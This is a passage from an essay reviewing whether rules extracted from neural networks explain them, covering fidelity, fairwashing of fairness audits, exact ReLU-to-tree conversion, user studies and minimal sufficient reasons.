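| Heart disease, tails | 77.7% | 82.9% | 60.6–94.8% |
| Diabetes, middle | 74.9% | 72.0% | 46.9–97.1% |
| Diabetes, tails | 69.2% | 70.0% | 39.2–99.2% |

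For diabetes, the accuracies are almost equal, but this is almost no evidence about fidelity, because two models that are each right about 70% of the time may be wrong about different people. For the middle of the breast cancer data, the network made no mistakes, so the rules' fidelity equals their accuracy.

On the breast cancer tails, the rules predict more accurately than the network but describe it poorly. The network was wrong in 24.1% of these cases and the rules in 9.1%, so the rules can have reproduced at most about two fifths of the network's errors. A doctor who used the rules to learn when to distrust the network would miss most of its errors.

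In a second experiment, the search also rewarded short rule sets. With the 80% split, the average number of conditions fell from 38.6 to 1.5 for breast cancer, from 132.4 to 7.0 for heart disease and from 102.9 to 5.8 for diabetes. Accuracy fell little and sometimes rose. NeuroRule's sets were shorter than those EVOTER evolved with the same reward in six of nine comparisons, although the paper describes them as consistently shorter. The accuracies do not support Kodavanti and colleagues' conclusion that a minimal set of rules can capture the network's behaviour without much loss of information. On the breast cancer tails, the short rules reached 92.5% accuracy, which raises their minimum disagreement with the network to 16.6%.

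The third experiment covered the case where the original data are no longer available. The researchers generated random inputs within the range of each feature, had the network label them, and evolved rules from the results. Compared with the first experiment, accuracy fell in 17 of 18 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. Kodavanti and colleagues think that the network is unreliable in regions where it had little training data, and that the rules copied its behaviour there. They treat this as a drawback, as it would be for someone who wanted to replace the network, but someone who wants to understand the network needs rules that copy its unreliable behaviour too. Without fidelity figures, though, we can't tell whether these rules matched the network more closely than those from the first experiment.

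### The same outputs for different reasons

Even a fidelity of 100% would not settle whether premise 1 is true. Suppose the lender's network approves everyone from certain postcodes, declines everyone else, and ignores income. In the lender's records, everyone from those postcodes has a high income and nobody else does. The rule "if income is high, approve" then matches the network's decision on every record. An applicant who was declined might take the rule as the reason and look for a better-paid job, when only a move to one of those postcodes would have changed the decision.

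Lakkaraju and Bastani use an equally simple example to prove that such cases are possible. Two inputs always have the same value. The model tests whether the second is at least 0 and the explanation tests whether the first is, so their outputs always agree. They also show that the inputs need not match exactly, as long as the other inputs can nearly reconstruct the one the explanation leaves out and a readable model can imitate the result.

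Some researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of fidelity. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, describe external fidelity as agreement in outputs and internal fidelity as agreement in how the two models reach them. They call internal fidelity "notably hard to assess". A common test ranks the inputs by importance in each model and compares the rankings. *ReasonX* (2026) gives an example from income data in which two decision trees correctly classified the same person as earning over $50,000. Both used capital gains, but one also relied on age and the other on education.

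The postcode case also shows why Bewley's question about the choice of test cases matters. The income rule has a fidelity of 100% on the lender's records. But if a researcher invented applicants whose postcode and income varied independently, with half of them in a favoured postcode and half on a high income, the network and the rule would agree on only 50% of them. TREPAN produces such applicants automatically, because it draws each input separately. The same method produced the impossible heart patients, but here it would reveal that the network uses the postcode. However, a tree of limited size would have to account for many applicants who do not exist.

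Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether people notice when a faithful explanation leaves out the real reasons. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features each. The model predicted who would flee or commit a new crime. First, they asked 47 law students which features such a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and the features they most wanted it to use were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

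The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features that the students wanted. This "black box" was a set of readable rules, so there was no doubt about which features it used. They derived three rule-based explanations from its outputs. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

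| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations were almost equally faithful, yet trust in the same model ranged from 10% to 88%. The students' written answers confirm that most of them based their decision on whether the explanation included race and gender. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed only correlations, but the warning apparently had little effect. Each group had about ten students, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

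Six other students could explore several explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. So a person who knows which question to ask can get a better answer from rules, although the group was very small.

### Fairwashing

A company could deliberately exploit this freedom. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the term for creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. They imagine a company that has to explain its decisions to a group complaining of discrimination. The company looks for a set of rules that closely matches its model but appears fairer, and presents those rules as the explanation.

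Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists, in which the first rule that applies determines the output. It looks for lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where β sets the importance of appearing fair and λ the importance of being short. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable output.

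For example, suppose a lender's network approves 50% of men and 37% of women, from equal numbers of each, so its unfairness is 0.13. A surrogate copies every decision about men but approves 72 more of every 1,000 women. Its unfairness is 0.058, less than half the network's, yet it agrees with the network on 96.4% of all applicants, because it changes only 72 of every 2,000 decisions.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on models that predicted high incomes from census data and reoffending from records of criminal offenders in Florida. The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For each dataset, they generated 50 rule lists under each of 12 settings. Among the lists with at most half the model's unfairness, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

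On the census data, the chosen rule list reduced unfairness from 0.13 to 0.058 with a fidelity of 90.8%. An auditing program that ranks inputs by influence placed gender second in the original model but last in the rule list. On the offender data, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%, and an auditor might well reject an explanation that disagrees with the model about one person in four. In another experiment on the census data, the method also worked when the model was a neural network.

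Producing a suitable explanation for one person at a time was even easier. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and whose close neighbours in the data showed signs of unfair treatment. With fairness weighted most heavily, LaundryML found a rule list for each woman that gave her the same output as the model and had an unfairness of zero among similar people, so her explanation would show no sign of discrimination.

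A follow-up study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), covered four datasets and four types of model, including deep neural networks. The researchers tried rule lists, decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, as surrogates. For every model and every measure of fairness, they found a logistic regression surrogate with less than half the model's unfairness. These surrogates had fidelity above 92% on the census data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit default.

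Testing such a surrogate on people the company did not prepare it for is unlikely to catch it, because its fidelity was about the same for them. Fidelity often stayed high even when the surrogate was compared with other models. One surrogate matched the deep network it was made for in 95% of cases, and it matched three other models trained on the same data in 93% to 95%. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that fidelity alone is a misleading measure of an explanation's quality.

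Comparing fidelity between groups is more promising. In the lending example, the surrogate agrees with the network about every man but only 92.8% of women. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, base a detection method on such differences. In their experiments, the differences were significantly larger for deliberately fairwashed surrogates than for honest ones, and they report that the method also worked against an adversary who knew about it. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, caution that every imperfect surrogate shows some difference between groups, and that no method can rule out fairwashing in general.

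*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes AXE, a measure that scores the explanations themselves. In a replication of an earlier attack, AXE always scored correct explanations higher than manipulated ones. However, the explanations in that test gave the importance of each input, so the result does not show that AXE would work for rules.

Discrimination can also be hard to find in a surrogate that contains it. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) found that the test revealing discrimination could sit much lower in a decision tree than they had expected, rather than among the first tests, which makes readers more likely to overlook it. The discrimination was even easier to hide when the model discriminated against only part of the disadvantaged group.

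### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects surrogates as explanations. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. If a surrogate agrees with a network 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Rudin argues that because users cannot know which tenth, they can trust neither the explanation nor the network.

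She adds that a surrogate with nearly identical outputs may still use completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS quite possibly does not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If so, the surrogate made COMPAS look as if it used race when it did not, which is the reverse of fairwashing. Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

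The claim that explanations *must* be wrong is too strong. The loan rule matches its unit in all eight cases, and some methods convert much larger networks into rules with 100% fidelity. Rudin would answer that a network with an exact, readable equivalent was interpretable all along, and that the lender might as well use the rule. That is convincing for the loan unit. For larger networks, the exact rules may be far too long to read, so the objection is then that they are hard to understand. Hybrid networks that compute a formula themselves have no separate surrogate that could be wrong.

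Rules with an average fidelity of 90% may include some that almost always match the network and others that are little better than guesses. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, give a more practical answer to the argument about the unknown tenth. They extract a decision tree and estimate, for each leaf, how often the network gives the output stated there. They hold back a third of the training cases and use them to check the tree against the network. For each new case, they calculate the probability of an output twice, once assuming the network's output is "yes" and once assuming it is "no". The two results form an interval, which is narrow when there is plenty of evidence.

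They applied this to a network with five hidden layers that predicts whether a molecule blocks a certain liver enzyme. One rule predicts no blocking for molecules with a low logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, and has an interval from 96.1% to 100%. Another rule, which they label "indecisive", has an interval from 45.1% to 65.6%. A chemist can rely on the first rule to describe the network's output and ignore the second.

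Across 25 other datasets, the average fidelity of the trees was 88%. Without the correction, fidelity estimates from the trees were six percentage points too high on average. The correction reduced the average gap between estimated and actual fidelity from 6.4 to 1.8 percentage points and narrowed it on all but two of the datasets. Johansson and colleagues believe that this solves the problem of low fidelity in rules extracted without looking inside the network.

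Estimating how often each rule matches the network on held-back cases shows a user which rules to distrust, but an interval around 90% does not identify the cases in which a rule fails. The estimates also depend on new cases resembling the held-back ones. NeuroRule's breast cancer rules matched the network on 94.7% of unseen patients from the middle of the data but on at most 85.0% of those from the tails, so an estimate based on the middle would have been much too high for the tails.

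Knowing that the rules and the network seldom disagree doesn't help much if they disagree on the cases that matter. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict numbers and found that surrogates could follow a network closely and still miss whatever made it better than simpler models. Several surrogates were less accurate than a linear model trained directly on the data.

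Rudin's point about different features remains unanswered, because the intervals measure only agreement in outputs. With enough held-back applicants from the lender's records, the rule "if income is high, approve" would get an interval close to 100%, even though the network uses only the postcode.

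## Whether people can understand the rules

The lender's income rule fails as an explanation even though anyone can read it. Premise 2 is about the opposite worry, that rules can match a network perfectly and still be unreadable. This is easy to study in one large class of networks, because every network in it can be converted exactly into a decision tree. Fidelity is therefore not in question, which leaves only how a rule's form affects a reader's understanding.

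### Turning a network into an exact tree

The hidden units in these networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and its bias. If the total is above 0, the activation is that total, and otherwise it is 0.

Each hidden unit is therefore either on or off. A unit that is off passes on nothing, and a unit that is on passes on a weighted sum. Once we know which units are on, the whole network shrinks to a single weighted sum of the inputs. A series of yes-or-no tests can establish which units are on, and such a series is a decision tree:

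1. Test whether the first hidden unit's total is above 0, and make a branch for each answer.
2. On every branch, test the next unit in the same way, until the first layer is finished.
3. On every branch, drop the units that are off. The totals in the next layer are now weighted sums of the network's inputs, so test them in the same way.
4. After the last hidden layer, write down the weighted sum that gives the output on that branch. This is the leaf.

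In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) converted a tiny network that had learned to square a number *x* between −2.5 and 2.5 into a decision tree. The network had two hidden layers of two units each, which gave four yes-or-no tests and 16 leaves. It used leaky ReLU, a variant in which a unit that is off still passes on 0.3 times its total, but the conversion works the same way. Many of the leaves were impossible to reach. For example, if *x* is below −1.16, it is also below 0.32, so no number can pass the first test and fail the second. After Aytekin removed the empty branches, five leaves remained.

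| Range of *x* | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67*x* − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00*x* − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37*x* − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55*x* + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47*x* − 2.83 |

This tree is exact and easy to read, and it shows faults in the network that would be hard to find quickly from the weights. A number and its negative have the same square, but the boundaries in the table lie at different distances on the two sides of 0, so the network has not learned this symmetry. Near *x* = 0.1, the output is about −0.2, although no square is negative. The first and last formulas continue as straight lines outside the training range, so at *x* = 5 the network outputs about 14.5 instead of 25.

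### Why exact trees become unreadable

Each additional hidden unit can double the number of leaves, so the tree for a network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ leaves. Ten units allow 1,024 leaves, 20 allow about a million, and 64 allow about 18 billion billion. Aytekin describes the tree for a first layer of 64 units as already intractable. With a smooth activation function, such as the logistic function, the exact tree would be infinitely wide even for one unit, because a curve counts as infinitely many straight pieces.

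The actual number of leaves is usually well below 2ⁿ. With a single numeric input, each unit in the first layer can switch only once along the line, so two such units create at most three intervals instead of four. More combinations can occur with more inputs. In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) counted the remaining rules using EC-DT, a program that builds the exact tree and discards every rule whose conditions contradict each other. They used networks with two hidden layers of five ReLU units each, trained on 20 tasks that ranged from checking banknotes to steering a simulated sheepdog. The average number of rules per task ranged from about 10 to 282, out of 1,024 possible combinations.

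They compared these rules with those of the tree-learning program C5.0, which learned from the networks' outputs. EC-DT's fidelity was 100% on every task.

| Task | C5.0 rules | C5.0 conditions per rule | C5.0 fidelity | EC-DT rules | EC-DT conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 2.5 | 1.2 | 99.95% | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Wine | 4.5 | 1.7 | 94.5% | 27.4 | 10.0 |
| Satellite images | 70.8 | 5.0 | 96.8% | 80.9 | 9.0 |
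| HIGGS (particle physics) | 86.4 | 6.7 | 84.9% | 109.9 | 11.0 |
| Sheepdog, driving the flock | 1,098 | 5.3 | 92.7% | 282 | 9.0 |

For room occupancy, two or three very short rules agreed with the network in all but 0.05% of cases. Matching the network in every case took about 11 more rules and made each rule nine times as long. For the sheepdog task, however, the exact rule set was smaller, about a quarter of the size of C5.0's. Each condition in C5.0 compares one input with a cut-off, so C5.0 needs many small steps to follow a slanting boundary. Each condition in EC-DT uses a weighted sum of the inputs, so it can follow the slant directly.

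However, the conditions are hard to read. A rule for a larger lending network might include the condition "0.31 × income − 0.84 × debt + 0.12 × age is above 2.6". An applicant can check with a calculator whether this is true of her, but the sum doesn't correspond to any property she has a word for. Her rule would contain nine to eleven such sums, nearly all of them recording only whether a particular hidden unit was on or off, so it would mostly restate the network's own calculation as inequalities.

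Converting a network into a tree faster does not make the tree easier to understand. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extended the theory to networks for images and sequences, and wrote a program, RENTT, that builds only the branches that the training data reach. It can add others when a new case needs them. For a network with 10,000 hidden units, they estimate from smaller tests that RENTT would take between 3 and 30 minutes if memory were no obstacle, and that EC-DT would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. Yet they call the resulting trees "possibly too complex to understand". They therefore use the tree to calculate how important each input is, so people would read a feature attribution instead of a rule.

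Trees grow much faster than networks because a network can use the same unit on every branch, while a tree has to repeat the test on each one. In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee show that *M* units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves whose tests are weighted sums. Converting a tree into a network doesn't cause the same growth. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a program that turns a user's decision tree into an exactly equivalent network, with a pair of units for each test. The tree is readable because a person wrote it, and it would still be readable if someone recovered it from the network.

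Every ReLU network, whatever its size, can be written exactly as a decision tree, so putting a network into rule form is not enough to make it understandable. Whether people can understand the rules depends on the number of rules and the form of their conditions, and both depend on what the network has learned.

### Exact rules with simple conditions

Weighted sums are not the only way to write exact rules. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, restrict the inputs to categories, sorting any numbers into ranges first, so that every condition has a form like "colour = red". They illustrate the method with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour, red or yellow, and its size, small, medium or big. Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, which allows them to simplify the totals of the two hidden units. If *r* is 1 for a red tomato and *s* is 1 for a medium or big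 one, and each is 0 otherwise, the totals are

unit 1: 3*r* + *s* − 3

unit 2: *r* + *s* − 1

and the network's output is "ripe" if the two activations add up to at least 1. For a big red tomato, both activations are 1, so the output is "ripe". For a small red one, both totals are 0. For a yellow one, neither total is above 0 whatever the size. The program works forward through the layers in this way, noting which categories switch each unit on and what weighted sum it then passes on. It ends with two rules, "if red and medium, ripe" and "if red and big, ripe". All other tomatoes are unripe.

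Lal and Mithal then applied the program to networks with nine hidden units, six in the first layer and three in the second. The table counts only the rules for a positive output, such as an income above $50,000. The shortened lists contain the rules that apply to at least one training case.

| Task | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Fidelity on the network's errors |
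|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full lists have 100% fidelity, and each rule is readable on its own, with at most nine conditions in everyday terms. But the income list is too long to understand as a whole. The training data contained 1,793 different positive cases, and reading all of them would take a seventh of the time needed to read the rules. A list of those cases would not cover new people, but the comparison gives an idea of how little the rules condense.

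The lists are long partly because the program, to save computing time, makes every rule begin with the first feature, then add the second, and so on. A simple rule about the fifth feature has to be repeated with different values of the first four. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that this breaks up rules. A better search would probably find shorter lists, but a short list does not always exist. The parity problem that Zilke and colleagues used cannot be solved with fewer "and" rules than the 128 that DeepRED produced.

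Shortening the lists reduces fidelity only slightly on average, and Lal and Mithal conclude that the rules can be "safely pruned". But the last column of the table gives a reason to doubt this. Removing 19 of the 182 rules for cars meant that the list matched only 53.8% of the network's errors instead of all of them. Removing 38 of the 280 rules for nursery admission had almost the same effect. These percentages are rough because they appear to be based on only 13 and 32 errors. The pattern still makes sense, because the removed rules cover combinations that never came up in training, and a network is likely to go wrong on those. The shorter list is enough for a reader who wants to know how the network usually decides, but someone looking for its mistakes needs the removed rules too.

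The length of a rule list matters much less to someone asking about a single case. A woman whom the income network classifies as a high earner needs only the rule that applies to her, not the 12,801 others. An auditor who wants to know how the network treats women in general has to consider all the rules. Exact rule lists of this kind are therefore far more promising as local explanations than as global ones.

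### Measures of comprehensibility

Testing rules on people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually count rules and conditions instead. For trees, they also use depth, the number of tests on the longest path. Vilone and Longo (2021) describe several other measures in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*. One is the overlap between rules, which matters because a reader whose case meets the conditions of two conflicting rules has to know which one to follow. Another is the share of inputs that no rule covers.

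Vilone and Longo compared five extraction methods, including TREPAN, on networks trained on 15 datasets. They used eight measures, none of which required anyone to read a rule, and no method was consistently best. They also concede that nobody knows which properties make a rule set understandable to its users, so even a method that was consistently best might not have produced the rules that were easiest to understand.

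The loan unit shows how much these counts depend on notation. The comparison below of three ways to write its behaviour leaves out the default rule "otherwise decline".

| Form | Rules | Conditions in total | Longest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least 2 of 3" | 1 | 3 | 3 conditions |
| Separate "and" rules | 3 | 6 | 2 conditions |
| Decision tree | 6 | 16 | 3 conditions |

The tree has six times as many rules as the m-of-n version but isn't obviously harder to use. A loan officer can follow the tree by answering two or three questions in order, whereas the m-of-n rule requires her to check all the conditions and count how many are met. But the m-of-n rule is clearly better for remembering the policy or describing it to a colleague.

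Which method gives simpler rules can also depend on the measure. Besides EC-DT, Nguyen and colleagues tested Extended C-Net, which learns a C5.0 tree from the last hidden layer and then translates its conditions into weighted sums of the inputs. On the wine data, Extended C-Net needed fewer rules than C5.0, with an average of 3 against 4.5. But its rules had 6.5 conditions each, compared with 1.7 for C5.0, so its rule set was longer overall, at roughly 19 conditions against 8. Neither count reflects that a single Extended C-Net condition can involve many inputs.

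Some researchers limit how long a rule can be. Vilone and Longo mention that the designers of REFNE, an extraction method, allow at most three conditions per rule because they consider longer rules unintelligible. The EC-DT rules in the experiments above are all far longer. Such a limit is a reasonable rough guide, but it ignores who is reading. For example, a cardiologist may easily understand a rule that combines six familiar test results, while a patient may struggle with more than two.

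Experimental evidence also suggests that size is an imperfect guide to how well people understand rules. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lage and colleagues in which cognitive complexity, or how demanding an explanation is to process, predicted people's performance better than model size alone. NeuroRule's short rule sets are very likely easier to read than its long ones, but no one has shown by how much.

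Preferring short rule sets can also hide useful information. Researchers usually favour rules that cover many cases, because a few of them can describe most of the data. Vilone and Longo point out that a rule covering very few cases may capture a scientifically interesting exception. The rules Lal and Mithal removed were of this sort, and deleting them would improve the score on most measures of comprehensibility.

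### Experiments with people

Stan and colleagues found in their review that few studies involve people. In those studies, "understanding" refers to different things. Some test whether people can predict the model's output, some whether people like an explanation and find it clear, and some whether people rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on another. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, for instance, many of the law students understood the rules they were shown but still misjudged the model.

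Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to approve or reject loan applications. One group decided without help. A second group saw a model's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Each of four other groups also saw one kind of explanation: a rule, three similar applicants, a feature attribution, or three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would have changed the output. Participants practised on eight applications and were told the right answers, then decided on eight more without feedback, earning a small bonus for each correct one.

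The model was a random forest, not a neural network. Its rules came from Anchors, a program that looks for a few conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same output, in this case at least 95% of the time. Participants would have seen the same kind of rule if the model had been a neural network, so the results are relevant to how people use short rules, but they don't show how people would cope with several hundred rules.

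Cau and Spano had predicted that feature attributions would lead to the most accurate decisions, but the difference did not reach the significance level they had set in advance. Counterfactuals were the only other explanations that showed any sign of improving accuracy. The rules had no detectable effect, though with about 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit.

Participants in the loan study did not find rules significantly easier than other explanations, although Kathirgamanathan and colleagues repeat the common view that rule-based models are more intuitive. The only significant difference was that participants found counterfactuals less easy than feature attributions. When asked for comments, 12 people described the rules as useful and easy to understand, and 12 said they were hard to understand or complained that they came without reasons. One participant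 found it harder to decide because some rules contained more information than others.

To measure reliance, Cau and Spano deliberately chose eight applications on which the model did worse than its stated accuracy. It was right about five and wrong about three. The table shows how many people followed its recommendation on each application. These figures combine the groups, so they do not isolate the effect of rules.

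| Recommendation | Confidence shown | Share who followed it, for each application |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 90.4%, 85.4% |
| Right | Low | 71.2%, 56.2%, 44.2% |
| Wrong | High | 85.4%, 72.9% |
| Wrong | Low | 72.1% |

On average, people followed wrong recommendations 77% of the time and right ones 69% of the time. This is partly because two of the three wrong recommendations came with high confidence, compared with two of the five right ones, and confidence strongly affected reliance in the planned analysis. There is no sign that reading a rule helped people spot mistakes. In the follow-up analysis, Cau and Spano report an effect that depended on whether the model was right only for counterfactuals, which made people more likely to follow correct recommendations.

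This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a rule such as "if the applicant has a credit history and a high income, approve" can accurately describe how the model behaves even when the model is wrong. To notice the error, the reader has to know something about lending that the model doesn't capture. The study also did not test whether people could predict the model's output, which was shown on the screen, so a participant could have understood every rule and still lost the bonus.

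Cau and Spano summarise an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and others in which rules did better. When the model was confident but wrong, people over-relied on it more often when they saw similar examples than when they saw rules or feature attributions. So rules may do less harm than some alternatives, at least in that setting. Cau and Spano also cite several studies in which people's preferences predicted their performance poorly. In one of them, from 2025, explanations that seemed easy to understand were more intelligible but also more misleading. Asking users whether they like a set of rules is therefore a weak test of premise 2, though it is the easiest to carry out.

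Kathirgamanathan and colleagues interviewed three specialists, two in data visualisation and one in meteorology, while they used XALIGN, an interface that combines rules with feature attributions. The rules came from a random forest of 100 trees, which classified weather events by whether ice in the clouds appeared in a weather model's output, in observations or in both. The forest produces too many rules to read one by one, so XALIGN displays a square for each range of each feature instead of listing them. The size of the square represents the number of rules that use that range, and the colour behind it represents the attribution.

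A large square does not necessarily mean a large influence on the output, because the count includes tests deep inside a tree that very few cases reach. For example, the minimum height of an event appeared in many rules for all three classes but had little effect on the predictions. The meteorologist, who knew the subject best but had the least experience with explanation methods, found it harder than the other two to relate the rules to the attributions.

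All three specialists said they would use the tool on other data, that they could identify the features driving a prediction, and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. The interviews did not test that last opinion against the specialists' behaviour. Only one specialist agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two could not say.

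## When a rule explains a single output

The specialists who used XALIGN could name the features behind a prediction but did not always feel that they understood it. Under Premise 3, this could not happen, because a true, readable rule explains the output in any case it covers.

### Explanation as deduction from a law

The premise has a well-known precedent in the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that to explain an event is to deduce it from at least one general law and the particular facts of the case. The law and the facts must be true, and the deduction must depend on the law. In one of their examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The laws of heat and expansion and a description of the glass tube and the mercury entail this drop and rise.

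A rule for the lender's unit fits the same pattern:

- Law: the unit approves every applicant who has a stable income and no arrears.
- Fact: this applicant has a stable income and no arrears.
- Conclusion: the unit approves her.

Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so any argument that explains an event could have predicted it. Researchers who extract rules often rely on the converse when they measure how well the rules predict a network's outputs and treat success as explanation.

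Philosophers soon found arguments that seem to meet all the requirements and still explain nothing. In an example by Henry Kyburg from 1965, someone casts a spell on some table salt and puts it in water, where it dissolves. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the deduction works, but the spell had nothing to do with it. In Wesley Salmon's version, from 1971, a man regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not get pregnant. No man who takes the pills gets pregnant, so we can deduce the outcome from a true generalisation and a fact about him.

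Logic alone cannot exclude such cases, because an outcome that follows from certain conditions also follows from those conditions plus any others, however irrelevant. Salmon concluded that an explanation has to cite factors that make a difference. To find out whether a spell matters, we have to dissolve some salt without one. We can change a network's input and run it again, so irrelevant conditions should be easier to detect in a network than in nature.

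### Rules that cover a case without explaining it

The simplest hard case for premise 3 is a lookup table, which has one rule for every possible input. Each of the eight rows of the loan table is such a rule. Each is true and easy to read, and together they have a fidelity of 100%. But an applicant who asks why the unit approved her learns only that it approves everyone whose form is identical to hers. She cannot tell which of her answers helped. If the form also asked for her exact income, the rule might apply only to her.

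Decision trees can have the same fault in a less obvious form. Suppose an applicant has no stable income, no arrears and a home. Her path in the loan tree is "if no stable income, no arrears and a home, approve". Her total was 0.6 and would have been 1.5 with a stable income, but a reader of this rule could easily think that lacking one helped her. Her payment record and home are enough for approval whether or not her income is stable, so the income condition is irrelevant, like the spell on the salt.

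*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives the example of a decision tree for a small dataset about when people play tennis. For a humid, overcast day, the tree predicts play, and the rule taken from its path lists both conditions. The overcast sky alone guarantees the prediction, so humidity appears in the rule only because the tree tests it first.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

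Computer scientists have made Salmon's demand for relevance precise with the idea of a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define it for any model *M* with yes-or-no inputs. If *x* is the input to be explained and *S* is a set of features, then *S* is a sufficient reason for the output *M*(*x*) if

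*M*(*z*) = *M*(*x*) for every input *z* that has the same values as *x* on the features in *S*.

By this definition, the complete input is always a sufficient reason for its own output, so every entry in a lookup table qualifies. Most such entries are excluded if we also require a sufficient reason to be minimal, meaning that no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) note in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that we can test for minimality by dropping one value at a time. A sufficient set remains sufficient when we add values to it, so if a much smaller subset were sufficient, a subset with just one value fewer would be too.

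This gives a simple way to remove redundant conditions from a tree path. For each condition, we check whether the remaining ones still contradict every path that leads to a different output. The loan tree has three paths to "decline":

- stable income, arrears, no home
- no stable income, arrears
- no stable income, no arrears, no home

For the applicant with no stable income, no arrears and a home, the check goes as follows:

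1. Drop the condition on income. "No arrears" contradicts the first two paths and "owns a home" contradicts the last, so the income condition was redundant.
2. Drop "no arrears" as well. "Owns a home" does not contradict the path "no stable income, arrears", so "no arrears" has to go back in.
3. Drop "owns a home" instead. "No arrears" does not contradict the path "no stable income, no arrears, no home", so "owns a home" has to go back in.

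The result is "no arrears and a home", which is the reason a loan officer would give.

Removing irrelevant conditions can leave more than one reason. An applicant who meets all three conditions has three minimal sufficient reasons: income and payment record, income and home, or payment record and home. The loan tree gives her the first because it tests income and payment record first. A tree that made the same decisions but tested home ownership first would give her a different reason. All three reasons are true and minimal, so the rules provide no basis for choosing among them.

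Choosing the shortest reason sometimes leaves only one. One tree that Izza and colleagues take from a textbook predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. It predicts "skip" for a long follow-up message by an unknown author, and this prediction has two minimal sufficient reasons. One is that the message is long, and the other is that it is a follow-up by an unknown author. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) calls a reason "minimum" if no other sufficient reason has fewer values, so only the first qualifies. But for the applicant who meets all three conditions, the reasons are equally short.

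Izza and colleagues prefer reasons that use only the features on the path, so they would also choose the length of the message, which the tree tests first. They think other reasons give little insight into why the tree reached its answer. Their preference makes sense if the tree itself makes the decision, but it is harder to defend if the tree describes a network, because the network processes all its inputs together and the extraction program sets the order of the tests.

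With the m-of-n rule, no one has to choose among the three reasons. From "at least 2 of 3, and you met all 3", the applicant learns that she had one condition to spare, which she could not learn from any of the three reasons alone. A general rule can therefore explain an output better than a minimal reason for the single case. The clearest example is the parity problem, which is to decide whether an odd number of eight inputs are 1. The answer depends on every input, so the only minimal sufficient reason for any output is the complete list of eight values. Each of DeepRED's 128 rules for that problem is such a list. It contains no irrelevant condition, but a reader will not understand the output without noticing that the number of ones is odd.

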